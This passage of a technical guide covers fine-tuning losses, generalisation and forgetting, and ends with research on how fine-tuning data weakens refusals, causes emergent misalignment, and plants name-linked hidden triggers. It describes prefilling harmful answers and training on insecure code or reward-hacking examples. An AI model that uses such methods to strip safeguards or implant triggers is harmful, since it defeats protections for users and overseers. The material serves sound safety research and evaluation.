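$$p(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)^{1/(\gamma + 1)},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the entropy term. With $\gamma = 1$, two responses that make up 90 and 10 percent of the data would get probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Li, Qiu and colleagues class GEM with $1 - p$ as a loss that trusts the pre-trained model, but the two treat variety in the data in opposite ways. With the same two responses, $1 - p$ would favour giving the first a probability of 1.

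### Importance weights and KL penalties

Importance-weighted SFT, which Qin and Springenberg proposed in 2025, keeps the log-likelihood but changes how much each example counts. Suppose a source with distribution $\beta$ wrote the examples, and the reward $r$ is 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The model's expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \beta}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta(y)}\, r\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \beta}\left[\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\beta(y)}\right) r\right],$$

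because $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for every positive $u$. Only the $\log \pi$ in the last expression depends on the model, so SFT on the good examples maximises a lower bound on the reward. The bound is exact when the model matches the source and gets looser as the two diverge. If the model is ten times as likely as the source to write some response, the true ratio is 10 and the bound uses 3.3. Weights based on the ratio can tighten the bound, but a developer then needs the source's probabilities or an estimate of them, which are rarely available for text written by people.

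A KL penalty keeps the fine-tuned model close to its starting point. If $p_0$ is the starting model's distribution, and the loss is NLL plus $\beta$ times the divergence from $p_0$ to the new model (with $\beta$ now a number that sets the penalty's strength), the best prediction at one position is a weighted average:

$$p_i = \frac{q_i + \beta\, p_{0,i}}{1 + \beta}.$$

If the starting model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.40 and the data always contain "Lima", a $\beta$ of 0.25 lowers the target probability from 1 to 0.88. The penalty applies equally to useful and harmful changes. In the experiments on prompt loss, Shi and colleagues found that a strong penalty preserved scores on standard tests but almost eliminated wins on a test of open-ended answers. The penalty also requires the starting model's probabilities on every training example.

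### A teacher's full probabilities

A single correct token does not show which other tokens would have been acceptable. If a teacher model's probabilities are available, the student model can learn to match them at every position of the example text by minimising the KL divergence from teacher to student. The gradient on each logit is then the student's probability minus the teacher's.

In the three-token example from the first section, the student gives "Lima" a probability of 0.40, "The" 0.35 and the third token 0.25, and NLL lowers the logit of "The" most. If the student is instead trained to match a teacher that gives the three tokens 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the logit gradients are −0.20, 0 and 0.20, so the logit of "The" doesn't change.

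Storing the teacher model's probability for every vocabulary entry at every position would take enormous space. Ghita and Desai tested how many probabilities are needed by training Qwen3-1.7B to match a Qwen3-4B teacher. Keeping only the teacher's 15 most probable tokens, out of 151,936, gave 47.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 47.4 percent for matching the full vocabulary. Storing the 15 in advance, so that the teacher didn't have to run during training, cut the time per update by 38 percent.

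However, every student in this comparison scored below the original Qwen3-1.7B, which was already a finished chat model. The experiment shows that a short list of alternatives can reproduce full matching, but not that matching was worth doing. Rare tokens caused trouble here too. In early runs, the Qwen3 students often failed to close their reasoning until the researchers added the opening and closing tags to every list. A pair of Nemotron models failed the same way with lists of 13 or 26 tokens but worked with 131.

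This method also needs the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, or some way to translate between their vocabularies. It requires the teacher's token probabilities, but many commercial models don't provide enough of them, and an ordinary dataset of finished responses doesn't include them.

### A test before training

With only finished responses, the practical choice is usually between NLL, $1 - p$ and thresholded NLL. The mean probability that Li, Qiu and colleagues used to place their tasks is a cheap first test:

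$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where the sum covers the $N$ response tokens in a sample of training examples. It takes one pass of the untrained model over a few hundred examples, in the chat template that training will use. For the response in the Peru example, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, it is 0.70.

| Mean probability | Responses | Loss to try |
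|---|---|---|
| About 0.75 or higher | Up to several hundred tokens | Compare NLL, $1 - p$ and thresholded NLL |
| About 0.75 or higher | Long reasoning traces | NLL |
| Around 0.5 | Any | NLL, with the effort spent on better data |
| Near zero | Any | NLL |

The boundaries are rough, because the published values cluster around 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01. The second row is necessary because an average hides rare tokens. In the DeepSeek-R1 traces, about 55 percent of tokens already had a loss below 0.1 before training, so the mean probability would be at least 0.5 even if the model gave the other tokens almost no probability. Wrong labels can also make the test unreliable. They lower the mean probability, which points towards NLL, but NLL was by far the worse choice on the corrupted science questions.

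When the test favours a comparison, a developer can train a model with each loss on a few thousand examples and generate complete answers at the temperature planned for use. The developer can then compare the models by accuracy, pass@k and the share of answers that never finish, but not by training loss, because the losses are on different scales. If the model trained with $1 - p$ often fails to finish its answers, the developer should go back to NLL.

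## Generalisation and forgetting after fine-tuning

Whichever loss a developer chooses, SFT trains a model to continue correct text, but in use the model continues its own text, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and Yu and colleagues list it among the limits of standard SFT on reasoning traces. Training data can also differ from real use in other ways, for example in how requests are worded and which skills they require.

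### Whether errors compound

Suppose each token a model writes is acceptable with probability 0.999. If errors are independent and a single one ruins the response, a response of 1,000 tokens is good with probability

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

For 10,000 tokens, the probability is about 0.00005. But models fine-tuned on traces of about 9,000 tokens solve many hard problems, so either their error rates are far lower or the assumptions are wrong.

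A model tends to make many errors on the same hard prompts, so errors are not independent. At the rate above, a response of 1,000 tokens contains one error on average. If a tenth of the responses contain ten errors each and the rest contain none, 90 percent are good. A model can also repair some of its errors. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate of fatal errors is 0.0001 per token, and about 90 percent of responses are good even if errors are independent.

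The theory of imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions, long supported the pessimistic view. After one mistake, the learner may face a situation that no demonstration covered and keep making mistakes until the end. If it errs at a rate of $\varepsilon$ per step over $H$ steps, the reward it misses can grow as $\varepsilon H^2$, so doubling the number of steps can quadruple the missed reward.

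Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that training with NLL can avoid this penalty. If the expert always gives the same response to a prompt, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{learner}} \leq \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi| / \delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is the average total reward, $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The formula does not include the response length.

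The proof compares whole responses. The learner's text is identical to the expert's until the learner first departs from it, so the chance of departing anywhere in the response is the same whether the learner is reading the expert's text in training or its own text in use. For one prompt, that chance is $1 - e^{-\text{NLL}}$, where the NLL is the total over the response. The loss on correct text therefore measures the right quantity, provided it is summed over the response and not averaged per token. The 0.999 in the argument above is also not a constant. The error rate per token can fall as responses get longer, because the extra tokens help to train the same weights.

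The result assumes that the total reward does not grow with response length, which is true when a response is simply right or wrong. It also assumes that the same weights make every prediction, as in a transformer, and that some setting of those weights reproduces the expert exactly. If the expert varies its responses, as human writers do, the guaranteed gap shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many examples. If no setting of the weights matches the expert, the gap can again grow with length.

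Longer episodes did not widen the gap between learner and expert in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, but the gap did grow with length when a transformer had to close sequences of brackets. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex model, which the theory accounts for through $|\Pi|$.

### Whether SFT memorises

The bound compares learner and expert on the same kind of prompt. Researchers disagree more about whether a fine-tuned model can handle different prompts. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B under one rule and tested it under another. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to answer with compass directions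 and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

After a first round of SFT, the researchers continued training from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives accuracy under the changed rule, with per-step accuracy for navigation.

| Task | Shared start | After more SFT | After RL |
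|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT did badly, but RL improved only modestly on the card task, and its gain depended on a checking program that let the model revise its answers. RL raised accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 points with one round.

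Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of the failure to generalise to the training prompts. If jacks count as 10 in every training example, a model that always uses 10 has the same loss as one that reads the rule in the prompt. They tested which behaviour a fine-tuned model had learned using Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They told the model to answer with numbers instead of words like "up" or "left", but scored its answers by the old words. It solved 93 percent of the puzzles under this scoring, so it could still play but was ignoring the instruction.

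They then varied the prompts, replacing the four direction words with random ones in each Sokoban example and changing the values of the face cards. They also tried adding reasoning traces. These are the success rates for their Qwen model:

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger with two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, faces worth 5 | Cards, faces worth 11 to 13 |
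|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| Reasoning, fixed prompt | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| Reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| Short SFT, then RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed moves but hardly helped under the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where accuracy rose from 6 to 7 percent. Reasoning traces raised accuracy under that rule to 86 percent even with a fixed prompt, perhaps because the new rule also introduces numbers the model had not practised with.

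There are two reasons to be cautious about SFT's lead over RL in this table. The traces came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL, so the SFT models learned some of what RL had found. They also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same tests whose results they report.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied transfer to other subjects by fine-tuning base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long traces from Qwen3-32B. After one pass, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little in some other subjects and had become worse at following instructions. With more passes, most of these scores recovered and rose above the base model's. The table shows scores for coding (LiveCodeBench), graduate-level science (GPQA) and instruction following (IFEval).

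| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH500 | Coding | Science | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| 20,000 long traces, one pass | 92.9 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |
| 2,500 long traces, eight passes | 94.9 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,000 long traces, eight passes | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without traces | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human solutions from NuminaMath | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
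| Long traces for a number puzzle | 91.5 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Repeating a small set worked better than seeing a large one once, with the same number of updates and examples per update (second and third rows). The NuminaMath solutions, which also gave poor results in the comparisons of loss functions, lowered all four scores. Traces for a simple arithmetic puzzle improved science and coding, which suggests that the model learned a way of working as well as facts about mathematics. The strength of the base model also mattered, as a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test.

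These differences in design explain much of the dispute. Chu and colleagues trained on a single rule without long traces, then tested the model on a rule that contradicted it. More training strengthened the shortcut of always applying the training rule. Ren and colleagues trained stronger base models on varied problems with long traces, and more training helped on their tests, which never contradicted the training data. SFT can generalise, but training does little to encourage this when a shortcut fits every example.

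### Why some training causes less forgetting

Ren and colleagues started from base models and mostly measured new abilities. Developers who fine-tune a finished chat model also need it to keep the abilities it already has. Earlier sections described a loss of infilling skill after instruction tuning.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and RL. At the same accuracy on the new task, the SFT models had lost more of their other skills. The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's responses to the new task had moved from the original model's:

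$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. A curve based on $D$ explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image-recognition experiment it explained 96 percent, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58 percent.

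RL tends to keep this distance small because it reweights responses that the model already gives. Suppose a model begins its answer about Peru with "Lima" 40 percent of the time, "The" 35 percent and something wrong 25 percent. The closest distribution that is always right keeps the first two in proportion, at 53 and 47 percent. Its KL divergence from the original model is $-\log 0.75 = 0.29$. A dataset in which every answer begins with "Lima" pulls the model towards a distribution with a divergence of $-\log 0.40 = 0.92$. (This divergence runs in the opposite direction to $D$, but it predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment.)

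RL also penalises wrong responses, which could have explained its advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training only on the model's correct responses, sampled afresh throughout training, and the results resembled those of full RL. A method that used wrong responses from another model gave results closer to SFT. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than RL, so the training data matter more than whether the algorithm is SFT or RL.

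In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), RL caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen chat models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing RL's KL penalty usually made little difference. Lowering the learning rate for SFT reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with ten passes over the data instead of two.

They also found that SFT on correct responses from the starting model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially. This is likely because a fixed sample becomes out of date as the model changes, and repeated training on one response per prompt pushes that response's probability towards 1.

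### Dense feedback on the model's own text

On-policy distillation gives feedback on every token, as SFT does, but on text that the model has written itself, as in RL. The student writes a response, and a teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position. *Generalized Knowledge Distillation*, which Agarwal and colleagues published in 2024, is an early version. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes its purpose as narrowing the gap between training and use. A common form of the loss is

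$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the student's text so far. If the student begins with "The", the teacher's probabilities show how to go on from there. A fixed example that begins with "Lima" can't do this.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees a demonstration in its prompt. They report higher accuracy on new tasks than SFT and much less forgetting, and one model learned several skills in turn without getting worse at the earlier ones. The method depends on the model's ability to use the demonstration in its prompt, so it should help less with weak models.

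*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its method balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO on coding problems. Ordinary SFT on responses from the initial self-teacher produced less learning and more forgetting, which fits the finding by Chen and colleagues about out-of-date samples. The main drawback of all these methods is that the model has to generate text during training. Regenerating the data once per pass is a compromise that requires less compute.

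### What to test and when to stop

A held-out set drawn from the training data can't reveal most of these problems. A useful set of tests covers several kinds of change:

| Test | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| New training-task prompts, with complete generated answers | Errors that build up, or answers that never end |
| The same task with reworded instructions or changed rules | Dependence on a fixed prompt |
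| Harder or longer versions of the task | Shortcuts that work only on easy cases |
| Other subjects | Poor transfer, or too little training |
| Skills the original model had, including refusing harmful requests | Forgetting |

Low validation loss can be misleading because validation examples usually share the training prompts and always supply a correct prefix. The Sokoban model that solved 98 percent of familiar puzzles but none with renamed moves would probably have had a low validation loss.

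Stopping after one pass through long reasoning traces may leave the model at its worst. Ren and colleagues found that responses first grew very long and then shortened as scores recovered, so falling length is a sign of progress. They saw clear overfitting only when they trained for 16 passes at double the usual learning rate with no decay. Scores then fell even in mathematics, and responses grew longer again. Extra passes are riskier with short answers and a fixed prompt. Lin and colleagues found that accuracy on reworded instructions rose briefly and then collapsed, and that varying the prompts helped more than penalising the model for moving away from the original.

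Developers can also estimate $D$ at each checkpoint. They sample responses to new-task prompts from the original model, then average the difference between the log-probabilities that the original model and the checkpoint give those responses. If two checkpoints have similar accuracy on the new task, the one with the smaller $D$ has probably forgotten less.

### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

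The checkpoint with the highest score after SFT may be a poor start for RL. GRPO learns only when attempts at the same task receive different rewards. Suppose one checkpoint always solves 40 percent of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task a quarter of the time. The first has the better pass@1, but its attempts at the same task always receive the same reward. With eight attempts per task, the second has both successes and failures on about 90 percent of tasks.

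Too little SFT can be just as harmful. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to their card game without any SFT, every run failed because the model's rambling output made it impossible to extract an answer and reward it. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, RL could not restore performance under the changed rule. In the terminal experiments described earlier, models with similar scores after SFT also differed after RL, depending on whether tool outputs had counted in the loss.

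Yu and colleagues describe several SFT losses designed so that later RL can still improve the model, for example by preserving the relative probabilities of alternative tokens. A simpler precaution is to save checkpoints throughout SFT, discard those that often break the answer format, and compare the rest by pass@k and the share of tasks on which some attempts succeed and others fail. A short RL run from two or three of the remaining checkpoints tests them more directly than any score measured before RL.

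## Unwanted behaviour learned from fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can teach a model unwanted behaviour that no single example shows. SFT trains the model to produce each response given its prompt, so the effect of an example depends on what the model would have written after that prompt without it. For example, the response may state a fact that the model can't recall, or do something harmful that the user never requested. Even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, because safety training mostly changes how responses begin.

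### Facts the model doesn't know

Fine-tuning on data that contain only confident answers teaches a model to guess, because expressing uncertainty raises the loss. Suppose a training question asks which county a village is in, and the model has no information about the village. It does best by spreading its probability evenly over the 50 possible counties, which gives a loss of $\log 50 = 3.9$ if the county's name is one token. If it instead said "I don't know" 90% of the time and guessed the rest of the time, the loss would be $\log 500 = 6.2$.

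In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured the harm from fine-tuning a model on new facts. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model short factual questions and collected 170 answers to each, using ten different prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

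The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and accuracy was lower. A straight-line fit gave

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3k - 8.3u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples learned so far, as fractions of the dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning them costs about four points. The measured drop for such a dataset was from 43.0 to 38.8 percent.

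The researchers also trained models on one category of fact at a time. The "well-known facts" in the table are test questions that the base model always answered correctly when generating the most probable token at each step.

| Base model's answers to the training questions | All questions, best checkpoint | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best checkpoint | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
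|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Right only in random samples | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Never right | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

A habit of guessing can't easily explain the last column, since the model didn't need to guess those facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reproduces the effect and treats it as forgetting, in which new facts interfere with stored ones. Guessing probably matters more on unfamiliar questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that models answer these in the style of the unknown examples in their training data.

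Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". After training on data in which half the questions were unknown, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to 22 percent, while correct ones fell only from 43 to 36 percent. Accuracy on the questions it answered was unchanged after 50 passes over the data, perhaps because one reply to every unfamiliar question is easier to learn than thousands of separate facts. The study covered one model and short answers, so the figures may differ for longer text.

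### How harmless data weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that ordinary fine-tuning can undo part of a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. They gave each model 330 harmful requests and measured the percentage of answers that received a judge model's worst score. One pass over Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised this rate from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat. Adding 250 examples of refusals to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 did not lower it further.

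Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that the explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. The Llama 2 7B base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the test requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. A model can therefore seem safe even if training has changed only how its answers begin. The chat version gave harmful answers 42.1 percent of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

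Teacher forcing helps to explain this weakness. In an ordinary refusal example, every later token follows an opening such as "I cannot", so the model isn't trained to stop once it has begun to comply. To train this, 256 examples were added in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. The harmful part stayed in the context, but only the refusal counted in the loss. The 42.1 percent fell to 2.8 percent, while the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

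They also designed a loss for people who fine-tune a model that already has safety training. It multiplies the NLL gradient of each token by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + (p_t / p_{0,t})^{\beta_t}},$$

where $p_t$ is the current probability of the correct token and $p_{0,t}$ is the original model's. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was originally. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is 0.02 when $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.89 when $\beta_t = 0.1$. The opening therefore stays close to the original model's, while the rest can change almost freely. These are the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, which gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of the requests before fine-tuning:

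| Fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, NLL | Harmful answers, new loss | Task score, NLL | Task score, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |

Llama scored four points lower in mathematics with the new loss. Gemma 1.1 7B's score didn't fall, but that model needed little protection from harmless data, since its rate of harmful answers never rose above 2.9 percent with NLL. The method can't stop someone who controls the training code from using NLL instead.

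These models are old, but the problem remains. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that 100 harmless examples can be enough to disrupt refusals and that a few safety examples can restore them. They conclude that the model still represents the danger internally but no longer refuses in response. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result. Guo and colleagues also found that LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, reduced the early damage but gave less protection in larger runs.

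Other work tries to make the original safety training affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### Broad changes from narrow data

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with insecure code that the users had not asked for and were not warned about. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 20 percent for such answers, or 65 percent when the prompt resembled a coding task.

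Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes it from a loss of refusals, because an affected model may still refuse direct requests for harm. The paper also cites work that produced the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models using bad medical or financial advice.

A control dataset had the same insecure code, but its users requested the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Models trained on this dataset showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. With prompts masked, the loss is computed on exactly the same tokens in both datasets, and only the context differs. Because the loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, changing the prompt $x$ changes what the model has to learn to produce the response $y$.

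The earlier picture of a base model as a mixture of document types suggests how. Suppose a chat model is a mixture of a careful assistant, with a weight of 0.99, and a malicious one, with a weight of 0.01. The careful one writes insecure code unasked 2 percent of the time and the malicious one 90 percent. By Bayes' rule, one insecure answer raises the malicious assistant's weight to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.02} = 0.31.$$

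If the user asks for insecure code and both assistants supply it 90 percent of the time, the weight stays at 0.01. A shift towards the malicious assistant would affect every topic. This simplified picture agrees with Betley and colleagues' explanation that a request for insecure code makes the code understandable without malicious intent.

Fine-tuning on harmless responses can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced some in GPT-4.1 by training it on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The starting model matters too. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards.

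### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting uses the same principle deliberately. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics answers that were all in capitalised Spanish, computing the loss only on the responses. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both to write in Spanish and to use capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model later wrote capitalised English in 75 percent of its answers to a prompt that asked it to be concise. When the instruction was to use capitals, it wrote ordinary Spanish in 96 percent.

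For the insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the broad misalignment in GPT-4.1, although the model still wrote insecure code. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a closely matched one without any mention of the error did not.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), found that instructions work better if they already elicit the behaviour strongly before training. This fits the gradient of NLL, which is smaller for tokens that are already likely. If an instruction raises a token's starting probability from 0.05 to 0.60, the size of the gradient on its logit falls from 0.95 to 0.40, so training on that token should change the weights less.

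The main limit is that the behaviour can return when a prompt resembles the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found this after inoculation and other common remedies. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompt | Prompt resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Below 0.4 | 22.3 |
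| GPT-4.1, same mixture | Below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for a class | Near 0 | 7.1 |

The last row qualifies the original control experiment. GPT-4o, however, showed hardly any misalignment in the same test.

After inoculation, it can be hard to guess which prompts will bring the unwanted behaviour back. When GPT-4.1 had been trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction, even the system prompt "You are a direct, honest assistant" brought back some misalignment. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. When the inoculation prompt was restored after training, 21.6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training responses, compared with 11.6 percent if GPT-4.1 had written them. For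 DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning traces in the training data cut the rate from 6.3 to 3.1 percent.

### When clean data makes the problem worse

Adding good examples to fine-tuning data can make a model learn an unwanted behaviour that it did not learn from the bad examples alone. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

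This experiment relies on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through unrelated text to another model with the same starting weights. Similar results also appeared without subliminal learning. In one case, the unwanted examples were answers that exploited flaws in how a task was graded, paired with an inoculation prompt that asked for such answers. A model trained only on these examples had a misalignment rate of 6.7 percent under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3 percent for the model before this training. When these examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest were normal answers with a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7 percent under the inoculation prompt and was 4.5 percent under the normal prompt.

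The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose is that the name and the task always occur together in the bad data, so the model can't tell which one goes with German. The clean lists show the same task without the name or the trait, which leaves the name. Their simple regression model predicts that a prompt with the name but not the task will produce this fraction of the trait:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

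Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and $q$ is the similarity between their tasks, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ describe how hard it is to train the starting model to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the result is 0.03 for 5,000 bad examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises it to 0.76 if $q = 1$ but leaves it at 0.03 if $q = 0$.

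The experiments mostly follow this pattern. Either replacing the clean lists with general instruction data or removing the names from all the prompts eliminated the German entirely. The formula doesn't explain why Gemma 3 4B learned the trait from 50,000 or more bad examples alone. The language models were small, and the researchers built the bad data themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens by accident.

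### Checks on the data and the model

Before training, developers can sample the starting model's answers to any factual questions in the dataset. They can then remove the questions it never gets right or change the answers to "I don't know". Facts that it sometimes recalls are worth keeping, because training on them gave the best results in experiments by Gekhman and colleagues. Those experiments sorted questions by how reliably the model recalled the answers, and the sorting was less accurate with fewer than ten prompts per question.

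Reviewers should read each response together with its prompt and ask whether a well-meaning assistant would have written it in reply. If a strange response was a reasonable reply to a request that someone later deleted, restoring the request may prevent a broader change in the model's behaviour. Content filters can't replace this reading. The filters that Qi and colleagues tried in 2023 flagged none of the ten examples they used to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to put obedience first, though training on those examples raised its rate of harmful answers to 87.3 percent.

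*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores individual examples for risk, but such scores may miss effects that arise only in a mixture. Developers should therefore run a small trial on the full mixture as well as on each source. They should also look for names, system prompts or templates that occur in only one source, since these could become triggers. Clarke and colleagues suggest standardising such features but have not tested this.

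After training, the same tests should run on the starting model for comparison:

| Test | What to count |
|---|---|
| Facts the starting model knew, and questions it couldn't answer | Right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" separately |
| Harmful requests, in plain chat and in the format of the new task | Harmful answers |
| Harmful requests with the first few tokens of a compliant answer supplied | Answers that continue instead of stopping |
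| Open-ended questions unrelated to the training task | Misaligned answers |
| The same questions with system prompts, names and templates from each data source | Misaligned answers that appear only with these cues |

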